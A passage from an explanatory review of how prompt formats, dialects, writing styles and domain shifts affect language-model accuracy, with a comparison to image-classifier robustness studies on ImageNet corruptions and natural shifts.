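That study usually scored multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. The model doesn't have to write anything, but the method can misjudge a model that would have started its reply with some other word. Sclar and colleagues used a similar method for their main results, as did Su and colleagues for the open models. Hua and colleagues did not repeat those experiments, so nobody knows how much of the spreads a judge would remove. GPT-4o's result is open to a more direct objection, because Su and colleagues scored its written replies and had to replace the original extraction program, which failed to read them.

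Judges can be sensitive to prompts too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judge models ten questions under two equivalent sets of instructions. When the instructions changed, one judge chose a different response on two questions and the other on three. But choosing between two responses is probably harder than checking an answer against a known solution. When Hua and colleagues switched to a judge from another company, the open models' average scores changed by less than 0.2 points.

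The paper's check with human raters suggests that scoring is only part of the explanation. The raters assessed answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. This rose to 48% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Answers were therefore less consistent than the steady averages suggest.

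### Wrong answers and missing answers

Mehta found that, with the JSON template, the scoring program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of Phi-4's replies, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%. In 85% of cases, Phi-4 had begun with the symbols that open a markdown code block, although the template ruled out markdown. Many of those replies may have contained the right answer. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, which leaves little room for the template that puts reasoning before the answer.

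In other cases, the model's output contains no answer to recover. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, compared six prompts on six models and 10,000 maths questions. The original prompt asked for only the final answer, in a box, and showed a box containing the placeholder "ANSWER". Some models copied the placeholder, while others started to reason and reached the 50-token limit before answering. The researchers then added one worked example, "What is 1+1?", with its answer in a box.

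The table separates wrong answers from missing ones for four of the models. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of usable answers that were correct.

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | No usable answer | Correct among usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 22.1% | 33.7% | 44.2% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | With example | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0.0% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 22.7% | 34.7% | 42.6% | 40% |
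| Qwen2.5-7B | With example | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | Original | 0.5% | 1.1% | 98.4% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | With example | 34.8% | 25.6% | 39.6% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 19.4% | 78.1% | 2.5% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | With example | 19.2% | 80.8% | 0.0% | 19% |

Qwen3-8B's accuracy at maths was a third lower with the original prompt, but this was because the model left the placeholder in the answer box on 44% of the questions. It did no worse on the rest. It may have filled in the box mainly on easier questions, so its accuracy on those doesn't show that the original prompt improved its maths. A more lenient scoring program would not help, because a copied placeholder contains no answer. When Westerhoff and colleagues graded the original replies by a different rule, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

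The 50-token limit was the main reason for Qwen3-32B's low accuracy. On the hardest fifth of the questions, its accuracy with the worked example rose from 5.6% to 37.0% when the limit was raised to 1,024 tokens.

Confusing badly formatted answers with wrong ones can make a method look better than it is. Other researchers had reported that a small network could raise accuracy by choosing, for each question, which of a model's layers to skip or repeat. Westerhoff and colleagues reran that setup and found that the network's gains on the maths questions came only from fixing the format of the answers.

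Requiring a particular output format can worsen a language model's answers even when formatting errors aren't penalised. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. They accepted answers in invalid formats if they could extract them, and used a judge for maths. For the six open-weight models, 72 of 144 comparisons with free-form answers showed a statistically significant loss and four showed a significant gain. For some models, the researchers also blocked every token that would break the format. This raised the share of validly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 57.3% without blocking and 61.5% for free-form answers.

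Requiring a format probably lowers accuracy because it shortens the model's reasoning. Replies in a required format were typically 162 tokens shorter, and correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most. Most of the loss disappeared when the model first answered freely and then reformatted its answer.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a different cause. On 200 grade-school maths problems, asking for JSON lowered scores little or not at all, while blocking invalid tokens lowered them by 1.2 points in Qwen3-8B, 4.4 in gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. Lee and colleagues used harder problems, where shorter reasoning may do more damage.

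Format requests also affect replies that have no correct answer, where grading errors can't explain the change. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models for single words in 31 categories and found that answers varied less when the prompt required a format such as JSON.

### How format shifts differ from typos

Typos damage the words themselves, whereas a format change causes errors later, when the model identifies the parts of the prompt or writes its answer. Typos may disturb the model's internal states more than format changes do. Liu and Chu made one to three changes to each prompt and found that typos changed the hidden states the most, followed by formatting slips such as stray spaces and punctuation, and then paraphrases. They attribute this to typos breaking up tokens.

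Format changes also have no natural scale of severity, whereas misspelt text can be graded by the share of words misspelt. Sclar and colleagues looked for a scale by building sequences of three formats, each one edit away from the last. Accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both steps in 32% to 34% of the sequences, about the one-third expected if the three accuracies were in random order. The number of edits therefore does little to predict how much accuracy will fall.

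Researchers report the spread over a sample of formats, but the spread tends to grow with the sample size. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen it by at least five points in about 17% of tasks. Spreads from studies with 5, 10 and 30 formats are therefore not directly comparable.

Larger models are not reliably more robust to changes of format. In the delimiter experiments, Llama 3.1 70B's scores on CommonsenseQA varied more than the 8B model's. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters varied by just over one point on MMLU after Su and colleagues had fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions. Results with answer templates are also mixed. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that a JSON template lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on hard maths problems by 28.0 points and GPT-4o's by 12.2. But *LatentMD* (2026) found the small models more reliable when asked to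 write Python code containing the same triple quotation marks that enclose its text. They produced valid code 97.8% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the group of large and commercial models. All of the models produced valid JSON every time.

A model's training may affect how well it handles format changes more than its size does. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost almost no accuracy when Lee and colleagues asked for a format without enforcing it. When the format was enforced, GPT-5.4-nano still did well in JSON, but its maths accuracy fell from 88.9% to 29.5% in XML, where it often wrote a filler phrase instead of an answer. Its predecessor, GPT-5-nano, scored 86.7% on the same XML prompt. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training focused on JSON and did not carry over to other formats.

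## How do changes of style, dialect and domain affect language models?

A capable language model usually loses a modest share of its correct answers when a text is rewritten in another style or dialect, and some of the apparent errors arise because the rewrite changed the meaning. When the text comes from a different source, accuracy may not fall, or it may fall by more than 50 percentage points. Older models had the largest drops, on test sets that researchers chose partly because they were difficult.

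### Film reviews as tweets, scripture and verse

The style test in *aiXamine* comes from DecodingTrust, a collection of trustworthiness tests for language models. It starts with sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and adds ten altered versions of each sentence. The model must classify each version as positive or negative. In one version, a program misspells words and adds spaces, and in another it replaces modern words with Shakespearean ones. The other eight paraphrase the whole sentence in the style of tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible or romantic poetry, with a mild and a strong version of each style.

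The paraphrasing program produces the mild version by always choosing the most probable next word, and the strong version by sometimes choosing a less probable one. According to the aiXamine documentation, mild paraphrases stay closer to the original meaning and strong ones closer to the target style.

The table shows the percentage of altered sentences, in the strong version of each paraphrase, that each model judged correctly. The test counts only sentences that the model had judged correctly in their original form, so a model unaffected by style would score 100%.

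| Model | Misspelt | Shakespearean words | Tweet | Shakespeare | Bible | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 90.8 | 85.2 | 83.5 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o | 92.9 | 90.1 | 89.6 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.5 | 88.5 | 92.0 | 84.9 | 80.6 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.1 | 65.9 | 70.9 | 61.2 | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, distilled | 76.0 | 55.7 | 80.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 75.2 |
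| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.3 | 47.7 | 61.3 | 51.0 | 49.7 | 54.7 |

The first three models in the table made two to three times as many errors on biblical sentences as on misspelt ones. But the distilled Qwen model did slightly better on biblical sentences than on misspelt ones, and the smallest Llama model did worst of all on misspelt ones. Every model did better on tweets than on biblical sentences, which fits the claim in the documentation that tweets are less out-of-distribution because the web contains so many of them.

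Some of these scores are too low to be explained by failures of understanding. Guessing between two labels gives about 50%, but Llama 3.2 1B scored 39.3% on misspelt sentences, and another distilled model, R1-Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 14.1% over all ten versions. The prompt asks for exactly "positive" or "negative", so these models probably often gave no usable label, which is a problem of format.

### When the rewrite changes the meaning

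A paraphrase can alter the opinion as well as the style. One original sentence calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". The strong Shakespearean version calls it "a soberly sad look on young women", which no longer sounds like praise. The mild biblical version is supposed to be more faithful, but it adds "a few touches of the lace of the skirt". A paraphrase can also make the task easier. The strong tweet version drops the word "serious" and leaves a plainly favourable "refreshing look at teenage girls".

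The test compares the model's answer with the label of the original sentence. If the rewrite has turned praise into criticism, a model that classifies the new sentence correctly is marked wrong. Having people label the rewritten sentences would show how often this happens. If they agreed with the original label on only 85% of the biblical sentences, GPT-4o's 81.3% would be close to the best possible score.

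Comparing mild and strong paraphrases doesn't settle the matter. GPT-4o's score fell from 88.3% to 82.3% between the mild and strong Shakespearean versions, but the strong versions are less faithful as well as further from modern English. From the mild to the strong poetry versions, its score rose slightly, from 84.5% to 85.8%. The two settings therefore don't form a scale of severity the way the share of misspelt words does.

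To limit the problem, some researchers ask people to rate a sample of the rewrites, as Romanou and colleagues did with their paraphrases. Others replace the paraphrasing model with grammatical rules, which can't invent details. Rules work best where linguists have already described the differences between two varieties of a language, so studies of dialect often use them.

### Dialects of English

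Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, rewrote multiple-choice questions in six varieties of English using Multi-VALUE, a program whose rules come from a database of grammatical differences in spoken English. One rule turns "She is always studying" into "She always studying", and applying all the rules for African American English gives "She always be studying". The program changed only the questions, leaving the answer options and any supporting text in standard American English.

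The researchers tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini on questions from web searches, school science and MMLU. Most losses in accuracy were between 0 and 6 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini lost at most 1.6 points on school science. The paper's summary gives a much larger figure, a reduction of up to 20%, because that calculation counts only the questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English. The table shows both measures for MMLU.

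| Variety | GPT-4o-mini: change in accuracy (points) | GPT-4o-mini: correct answers lost | Gemma 2B: change in accuracy (points) | Gemma 2B: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | −6.1 | 4.8% | −1.2 | 10.7% |
| Appalachian English | −2.8 | 6.2% | +0.8 | 13.2% |
| Southern English | −1.7 | 7.6% | −0.1 | 16.9% |
| African American English | −2.3 | 7.7% | +0.1 | 15.6% |
| Indian English | −2.7 | 9.2% | +0.6 | 18.7% |
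| Singaporean English | −2.8 | 11.2% | 0.0 | 21.6% |

Gemma 2B lost more than a fifth of its correct answers on MMLU when the questions were in Singaporean English, yet its accuracy stayed at 34.1%. About 7 in every 100 answers went from right to wrong, and about as many went from wrong to right. Random guessing would score 25%, so Gemma was guessing on many of these questions, and almost any change in wording can change a guess. Counting only the answers that were right at first leaves out those that became right. Pan and colleagues prefer this measure because it identifies questions that a model can answer in one variety of English but not in another. It does that well for a model that seldom guesses, but for Gemma on MMLU it mostly shows that the answers are unstable.

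The figure for Chicano English has a different problem. The program had nothing to change in many of the questions, so the dialect score covers 6,772 questions while the standard score covers 11,672. GPT-4o-mini kept 95.2% of its correct answers when the wording changed, so the dialect itself can account for at most 3.3 points of the 6.1-point drop. The rest must come from comparing two different sets of questions.

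A few grammatical features account for much of the drop in performance, notably "it" in place of "there" ("it's a problem with the car"), a missing "is" or "are" before a noun, and "y'all". On questions where one of these three rules applied, that rule alone produced at least 45% of the full dialect's effect, and 64% to 85% in the American dialects. Dropping "the" rarely did any harm. Dialects share many of the harmful rules, so training on a handful of those rules might help speakers of several dialects.

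Rule-based dialect is an imitation, though speakers of several dialects checked Multi-VALUE's output. Multi-VALUE deliberately applies rare features more often than speakers do, which should make its text harder for models than real dialect. But Pan and colleagues cite other work in which models lost more accuracy on African American English written by people than on the rule-based version. People who write in dialect may also spell, punctuate and choose words differently, which the rules leave out.

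The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and Pan and colleagues warn that larger and newer ones may behave differently. But the direction of the effect is fairly consistent across studies. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) reviews English benchmarks on which models scored lower for Indian English in conversations and for five under-represented dialects across 12 datasets. DialectBench, a multilingual benchmark, covers 281 language varieties and ten tasks.

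Converting dialect to the standard language before giving it to a model helps in some cases. The Vietnamese paper describes a collection of more than 13,000 sentence pairs, from all 63 of the country's provinces, which researchers used to convert dialect to standard Vietnamese, improving translation and opinion classification. For English, Pan and colleagues cite a study in which asking the model itself to translate the question into standard English still left a large performance gap. *DiaLLM* (2026) reports that most dialect benchmarks test only whether a model copes with dialect in its input, not whether it can write in that dialect.

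### Early tests of domain shift

Text from a new domain has no clean original to compare it with, so researchers usually measure the effect of domain shift by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another for the same task.

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied such changes with seven datasets, measuring both how accurate models stay on out-of-distribution text and how well they detect it. To test accuracy, they split datasets by restaurant type, product category or genre, or paired two similar datasets, such as short reviews by film critics and long ones by the public. They compared older networks with BERT and its relatives, which had learned from large amounts of general text before training on the task.

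Newer language models performed much better than older ones when the style or domain of the text changed. On a task that involves rating how similar two sentences are, an older network's score fell by more than 35% when the test moved from one set of captions to another, while the score of RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on more text, rose slightly. A BERT model was trained on telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy was 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face speech. Larger models were not reliably more robust, but more varied training text seemed to help.

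To test detection, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to judge film reviews and treated low confidence as a sign that an input was OOD. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD texts and measured how many ordinary reviews it also flagged. A detector that caught 95% of the OOD texts by flagging at random would also flag 95% of the reviews. When the OOD texts were newsgroup posts, the older networks flagged nearly all the reviews, because they were often more confident about posts on motorcycles or space than about film reviews. BERT always did better than chance, but Hendrycks and colleagues described detection as far from perfect.

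The study tested accuracy on reviews from another site, to which the labels still applied, but tested detection on newsgroup posts, captions and other texts that weren't reviews. The results therefore don't show whether the detector would flag the milder shifts that the models handled well.

### Harder tests in BOSS

The robustness that Hendrycks and colleagues found may be partly due to easy tests. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, noted that the two film-review collections, which many studies use as a pair, are among the most similar of the sentiment datasets they compared. They built a harder benchmark, BOSS, with five tasks. For each task, they chose one large in-distribution dataset and three OOD datasets with different sources and content and, where possible, a large effect on accuracy.

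The table shows the scores of models fine-tuned on each in-distribution dataset. The scores are accuracies for the first three tasks and F1, which accounts for both missed and false answers, for the last two.

| Task | In-distribution | OOD 1 | OOD 2 | OOD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | Product reviews: 90.9 | Sentences chosen or written to fool models: 47.4 | Tweets: 49.9 | Film reviews: 75.2 |
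| Detecting toxic text | Online comments: 87.2 | Comments altered to fool models: 57.5 | Hateful tweets: 63.8 | Machine-written text: 68.8 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Mixed genres: 89.4 | Pairs written to fool models: 36.2 | Contracts: 37.1 | Machine-written pairs: 63.3 |
| Finding names | Wikipedia: 79.9 | News: 69.1 | Legal text: 48.0 | Social media: 45.5 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Wikipedia: 93.1 | Questions written to fool models: 51.2 | News: 63.8 | Quiz questions with search results: 37.5 |

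These losses are far larger than those from typos or dialect, but they don't show how much a typical change of domain lowers performance. Yuan and colleagues favoured datasets that caused large drops, and four of the fifteen contain text designed to make models fail. The altered comments in the second row come from the same source as the training data, so their topic hasn't changed.

Yuan and colleagues varied the models' size, the number of training steps, the amount of training data and how much of each model they trained. In most cases, OOD scores rose with in-distribution scores, but by less. In some tasks, the OOD scores stayed flat or fell before they rose. On the artificially altered comments, however, OOD accuracy fell steadily as in-distribution accuracy rose, probably because the models had come to rely on cues that the alterations removed. Under most natural changes in the same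 task, the two rose together.

Yuan and colleagues also tried five established methods for making models more robust, including altering the training text, but none consistently improved on ordinary fine-tuning. General-purpose language models already looked more promising in 2023. Given no examples of the task, GPT-3.5 scored lower than the fine-tuned models on all five in-distribution datasets but higher on eight of the fifteen out-of-distribution datasets. On the sentences meant to fool sentiment models, GPT-3.5 scored 74.5%, compared with 47.4% for the fine-tuned models.

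Yuan and colleagues conceded that they could not tell which of their datasets were OOD for models like GPT-3.5, and that only text written after the training data was collected was certain to be new. Kumar and Mishra (2025) later tried to be more specific in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, separating unfamiliar style, knowledge and languages.

### Real prompts across time, users and places

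Seegmiller and Preum measured how users' prompts shift and tested how those shifts affect models. Their framework, LENS, uses about 479,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the collection into 12 equal time periods. They also formed eight user groups, based on when people first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day, and chose nine cities and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

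They then fine-tuned three base models, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, on each of 27 sets of prompts and replies, which produced 81 models. For instance, they tested a model trained on prompts from Tokyo on prompts from California, and compared it with an "oracle", a copy of the same base model trained on other prompts from California. Both models answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o judged which reply was better. There were 192 combinations of training and test data. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the oracle won.

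| Shift | Combinations | Average MAUVE | Oracle won (loss rate) | Oracle lost | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate was 73%, which the paper describes as a large performance drop. The loss rate measures how often the judge preferred the oracle's answer, not how much better that answer was or whether accuracy fell. If two models answer 100 questions correctly, but the judge prefers one model's answers 88 times because they give a little more detail, the other model's loss rate is 88% even though it made no mistakes. GPT-4o was instructed to consider depth, creativity and level of detail as well as accuracy, and many of the prompts, such as requests for stories, have no correct answer.

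In the comparisons over time, the oracle won about 54% of those that had a winner, a small advantage given that two equally good models would each win half. The average of 73% is higher because it includes two other sets of comparisons in which the oracle won much more often.

MAUVE, the measure of similarity in the table, compares two collections of text, P and Q. The language model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar prompts. An algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters and calculates what share of each collection falls into each cluster. For example, a cluster of coding questions might contain 60% of P but only 10% of Q. MAUVE mixes P and Q in different proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1, and calculates how far P and Q each diverge from each mixture. The MAUVE score is the area under the curve obtained by plotting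 these two divergences against each other, on a scale where 1 means no divergence. Scores range from close to 0, for collections with no clusters in common, to 1, for identical collections.

Lower MAUVE scores tended to come with higher loss rates within each type of shift, but not across types. Prompts from different user groups were the most similar, with an average score of 0.61, but the loss rate for user groups was twice that for time. Tokyo and California had a score of 0.54, the same as the average for time, but the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's.

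The design of the study may explain part of this. A model tested on period 5 might have trained on periods 0 to 2 and its oracle on periods 0 to 5, so both had learned from prompts from periods 0 to 2. The models for user groups and places shared no such data with their oracles. Heavy users also tended to send the same template repeatedly with small changes. No prompt appeared in both the oracle's training data and the test, but the oracle may still have trained on near-copies of test prompts.

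### Several changes at once

A change of domain usually changes more than the topic. Yuan and colleagues trained a sentiment model on Amazon product reviews and tested it on several other collections before choosing the datasets for BOSS. Five of their results show that many things differ at once.

| Test text | Average length (words) | Possible labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 55 | 3 | 90.9% |
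| Yelp reviews | 132 | 3 | 89.3% |
| IMDb film reviews | 229 | 2 | 92.7% |
| SST film reviews | 19 | 3 | 75.2% |
| Tweets | 20 | 3 | 49.9% |

The change of topic from products to films does not seem to explain the 16-point or so drop in accuracy on SST, since accuracy rose slightly on IMDb, which also consists of film reviews. SST's sentences are much shorter, come from critics rather than the public, and can be neutral as well as positive or negative. Any of these differences could explain the loss. The neutral label alone seems an unlikely cause, since Yelp has one too, but neutral sentences may be harder to recognise when they are short. Accuracy was another 25 points lower on the tweets, which are as short as the SST sentences. The tweets have different topics, slang and punctuation, and the people who labelled them may have drawn the line between neutral and positive in a different place.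 That difference in labelling would be a concept shift, which a model could not overcome by getting better at reading tweets.

Prompts from real users are even more mixed. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts, each pairing a typical prompt from the training data with an especially untypical one from the test data. In one pair, the training prompt is a request for sentences containing the word "impartial", while the test prompt gives instructions for generating image descriptions in a specified layout. The two prompts differ in task, topic, vocabulary, length and format.

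The differences between places are just as hard to interpret. Both of the published examples from Pennsylvania that ask for a script are about American college sport, which may reflect the region or a single user. One example from Paris is in French, although the researchers had tried to keep only English prompts. A model could lose on the Parisian prompts because it handles French, English written by French speakers, or requests for software documentation poorly, and the loss rate alone doesn't show which.

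## What did image classification show about artificial corruption and natural change?

Image classifiers that withstand artificial corruption often do no better than others on photographs that differ naturally from their training data, though they can do better when the natural change resembles the corruption. Researchers tested this on hundreds of models around 2020, so their results are a useful precedent for asking whether robustness to typos carries over to other changes in text.

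Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 object categories. ImageNet-C, the image counterpart of a typo generator, applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, artificial fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five severities. In a natural shift, the images are unaltered but come from a different source, such as new photographs or paintings.

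### Effective robustness

More accurate models usually do better on shifted images too, so a high score on shifted images may only reflect high ordinary accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, corrected for this with a measure called effective robustness. It is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that its ordinary accuracy predicts:

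ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracies on ordinary and shifted images, and β is a trend fitted to models with standard training. The trend is close to a straight line when both accuracies are converted with logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. β is therefore defined by logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b, with w and b fitted to those models.

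Suppose that w is 1 and b is −0.5, so a model's predicted logit on shifted images is its logit on ordinary images minus 0.5. An old model scores 70% on ordinary images and 59% on shifted ones. A new model, trained with added noise, scores 80% and 71%. Its shifted accuracy is 12 points higher and its drop is 9 points instead of 11, but almost any model with its ordinary accuracy would have done as well. The logit of 80% is 1.39, so the predicted logit is 0.89, which converts to an accuracy of 70.8%. The new model's effective robustness is therefore only 0.2 points.

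A training method can produce high effective robustness and still not be useful, because it may lower accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test. Taori and colleagues found this with adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to mislead it. On a test that uses neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but for one common type of network, the training lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points.

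### Little transfer to new photographs

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions. The artificial shifts included 38 corruptions, and the seven natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Among models that had extra training data or a method meant to improve robustness, effective robustness to the average corruption had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one explained about 6% of the variation in the other. Several models did much better than predicted on corrupted images but hardly better than predicted on the new photographs.

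Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception. A model trained on 11,000 categories of images had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on the natural dataset shifts, and models trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5 points. But a model trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored slightly below the trend. In the best case on ImageNetV2, extra data reduced the drop in accuracy only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

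Some individual corruptions, including changes in brightness and blur, predicted natural robustness better than the average across corruptions did, so they can help to identify robust models. But training on them produced little effective robustness on the new datasets.

### Gains on paintings and blurry photographs

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about artificial corruption. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs and ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. They also used photographs of shopfronts and clothing, which let them change one factor at a time, such as the country.

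The table gives error rates for ResNet-50, a standard network, trained with different kinds of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training data. AugMix combines simple operations such as shifting an image and reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through another network whose internal calculations have been disturbed.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | Shopfronts, North America | Shopfronts, France |
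|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |

DeepAugment reduced errors on renditions by 6.1 points, although it improved results on ordinary photographs by only 0.4 points. Combining it with AugMix reduced errors on renditions by 10.7 points, and a larger network without either reduced them by 5.2. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the blurry photographs. On French shopfronts, however, DeepAugment made the network slightly worse, and no method helped much. The clothing tests, which varied viewpoint, size and how much of a garment was hidden, showed no substantial gain beyond what ordinary accuracy explained.

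### How both results can hold

The two studies agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues also found that combining DeepAugment and AugMix gave substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-R, at 11.2 points. The studies differ mainly in the natural shifts they examined. ImageNetV2 contains photographs much like the originals, whereas paintings and blurry photographs have different textures and fine detail, which many corruptions also alter. French shopfronts differ in architecture and design, which noise and blur don't imitate.

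Hendrycks and colleagues called their gains on renditions and blur a "resounding validation" of artificial benchmarks. Those gains do show that training on altered images can help with natural shifts, but the shopfront and clothing results show that success on corrupted images doesn't guarantee gains on natural shifts.

Resemblance between the training and test images may also explain the mixed results with extra data. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images reduced the error rate on renditions by only 1.1 percentage points. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images helped more, but Instagram contains many renditions, which ImageNet's creators had tried to exclude.

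Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, directly tested whether image models do better on corruptions that resemble the alterations used in training. They treated two alterations as similar if both changed an image network's internal features in similar ways. They then trained models with 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between error and the distance to the nearest training alteration was above 0.6, so models generally made fewer errors when a corruption resembled something in their training.

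They also built a second benchmark from ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C and adjusted it to be about equally hard for a network with standard training. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their results, show how much each method reduced the error rate compared with standard training.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, dissimilar corruptions | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, dissimilar corruptions |
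|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| Patches of noise | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Training on patches of noise and training with AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix kept more than half of its advantage while patches of noise lost most of theirs. Mintun and colleagues suggest that varied training alterations are more likely to include something close to an unfamiliar corruption. They propose the same explanation for the conflicting findings on natural shifts, although they didn't test natural shifts. Similarly, training the early translation models in Belinkov and Bisk's study on swapped letters did not help with neighbouring-key errors.

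### Choosing better corruptions

If transfer depends on resemblance, a benchmark with more varied corruptions should predict natural robustness better. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured how much training on each of 40 corruptions helped with the others. They used these measurements to sort the corruptions into six groups, including blurs, colour distortions, changes in lighting and spatial changes such as rotation. Across 21 models, the average correlation between losses from two corruptions was 0.67 for corruptions in the same group and 0.10 for those in different groups.

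They then assembled thousands of benchmarks and correlated the losses on each with losses on five natural test sets. The average correlation was 0.668 when a benchmark's six corruptions came from two groups and 0.716 when they came from all six groups. Using three corruptions from every group raised the average to 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C. The improvement was largest on ImageNet-R, where the correlation rose from 0.565 to 0.707. On ImageNetV2 it fell from 0.857 to 0.785, and the researchers could not explain why.

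These correlations are much higher than the 0.24 in the earlier study, partly because Laugros and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy without subtracting what ordinary accuracy predicts. They report checking that the models' ordinary accuracies were comparable, but differences in ordinary accuracy could still explain part of the correlation.

The same caution applies to a later study of street scenes, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that label every part of an image, such as road or pedestrian. Average performance under artificial corruption correlated at 0.759 with performance on real photographs taken at night or in rain, snow and fog. Performance on artificial and real snow correlated at 0.867, but for fog the correlation was only 0.349. Artificial frost predicted performance in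 real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680, so a corruption's name is evidently a poor guide to what it predicts.

### When ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

Effective robustness depends on a reliable trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for such trends across more than 3,000 trained models. On ImageNetV2, ordinary accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in shifted accuracy after a transformation similar to the logit. Changing a model's design, size or training time usually moved it along the same trend line.

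The relationship did not hold for images of tissue from a hospital outside the training data. Models that detected tumours with about 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored between 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% on the new one. Artificial corruption could also weaken the relationship. On a set of small images, ordinary accuracy explained 99% of the variation in accuracy under artificial fog but only 44% under random noise. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, the 44% rose to 93%.

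Later work found more exceptions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that accuracy on shifted data can fall as accuracy on ordinary test data rises, and that earlier studies could miss this because of the models they selected. Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the trend, according to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024). *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* found that the trend can fit a whole test set well even when it does not hold for coherent groups of images within that set.

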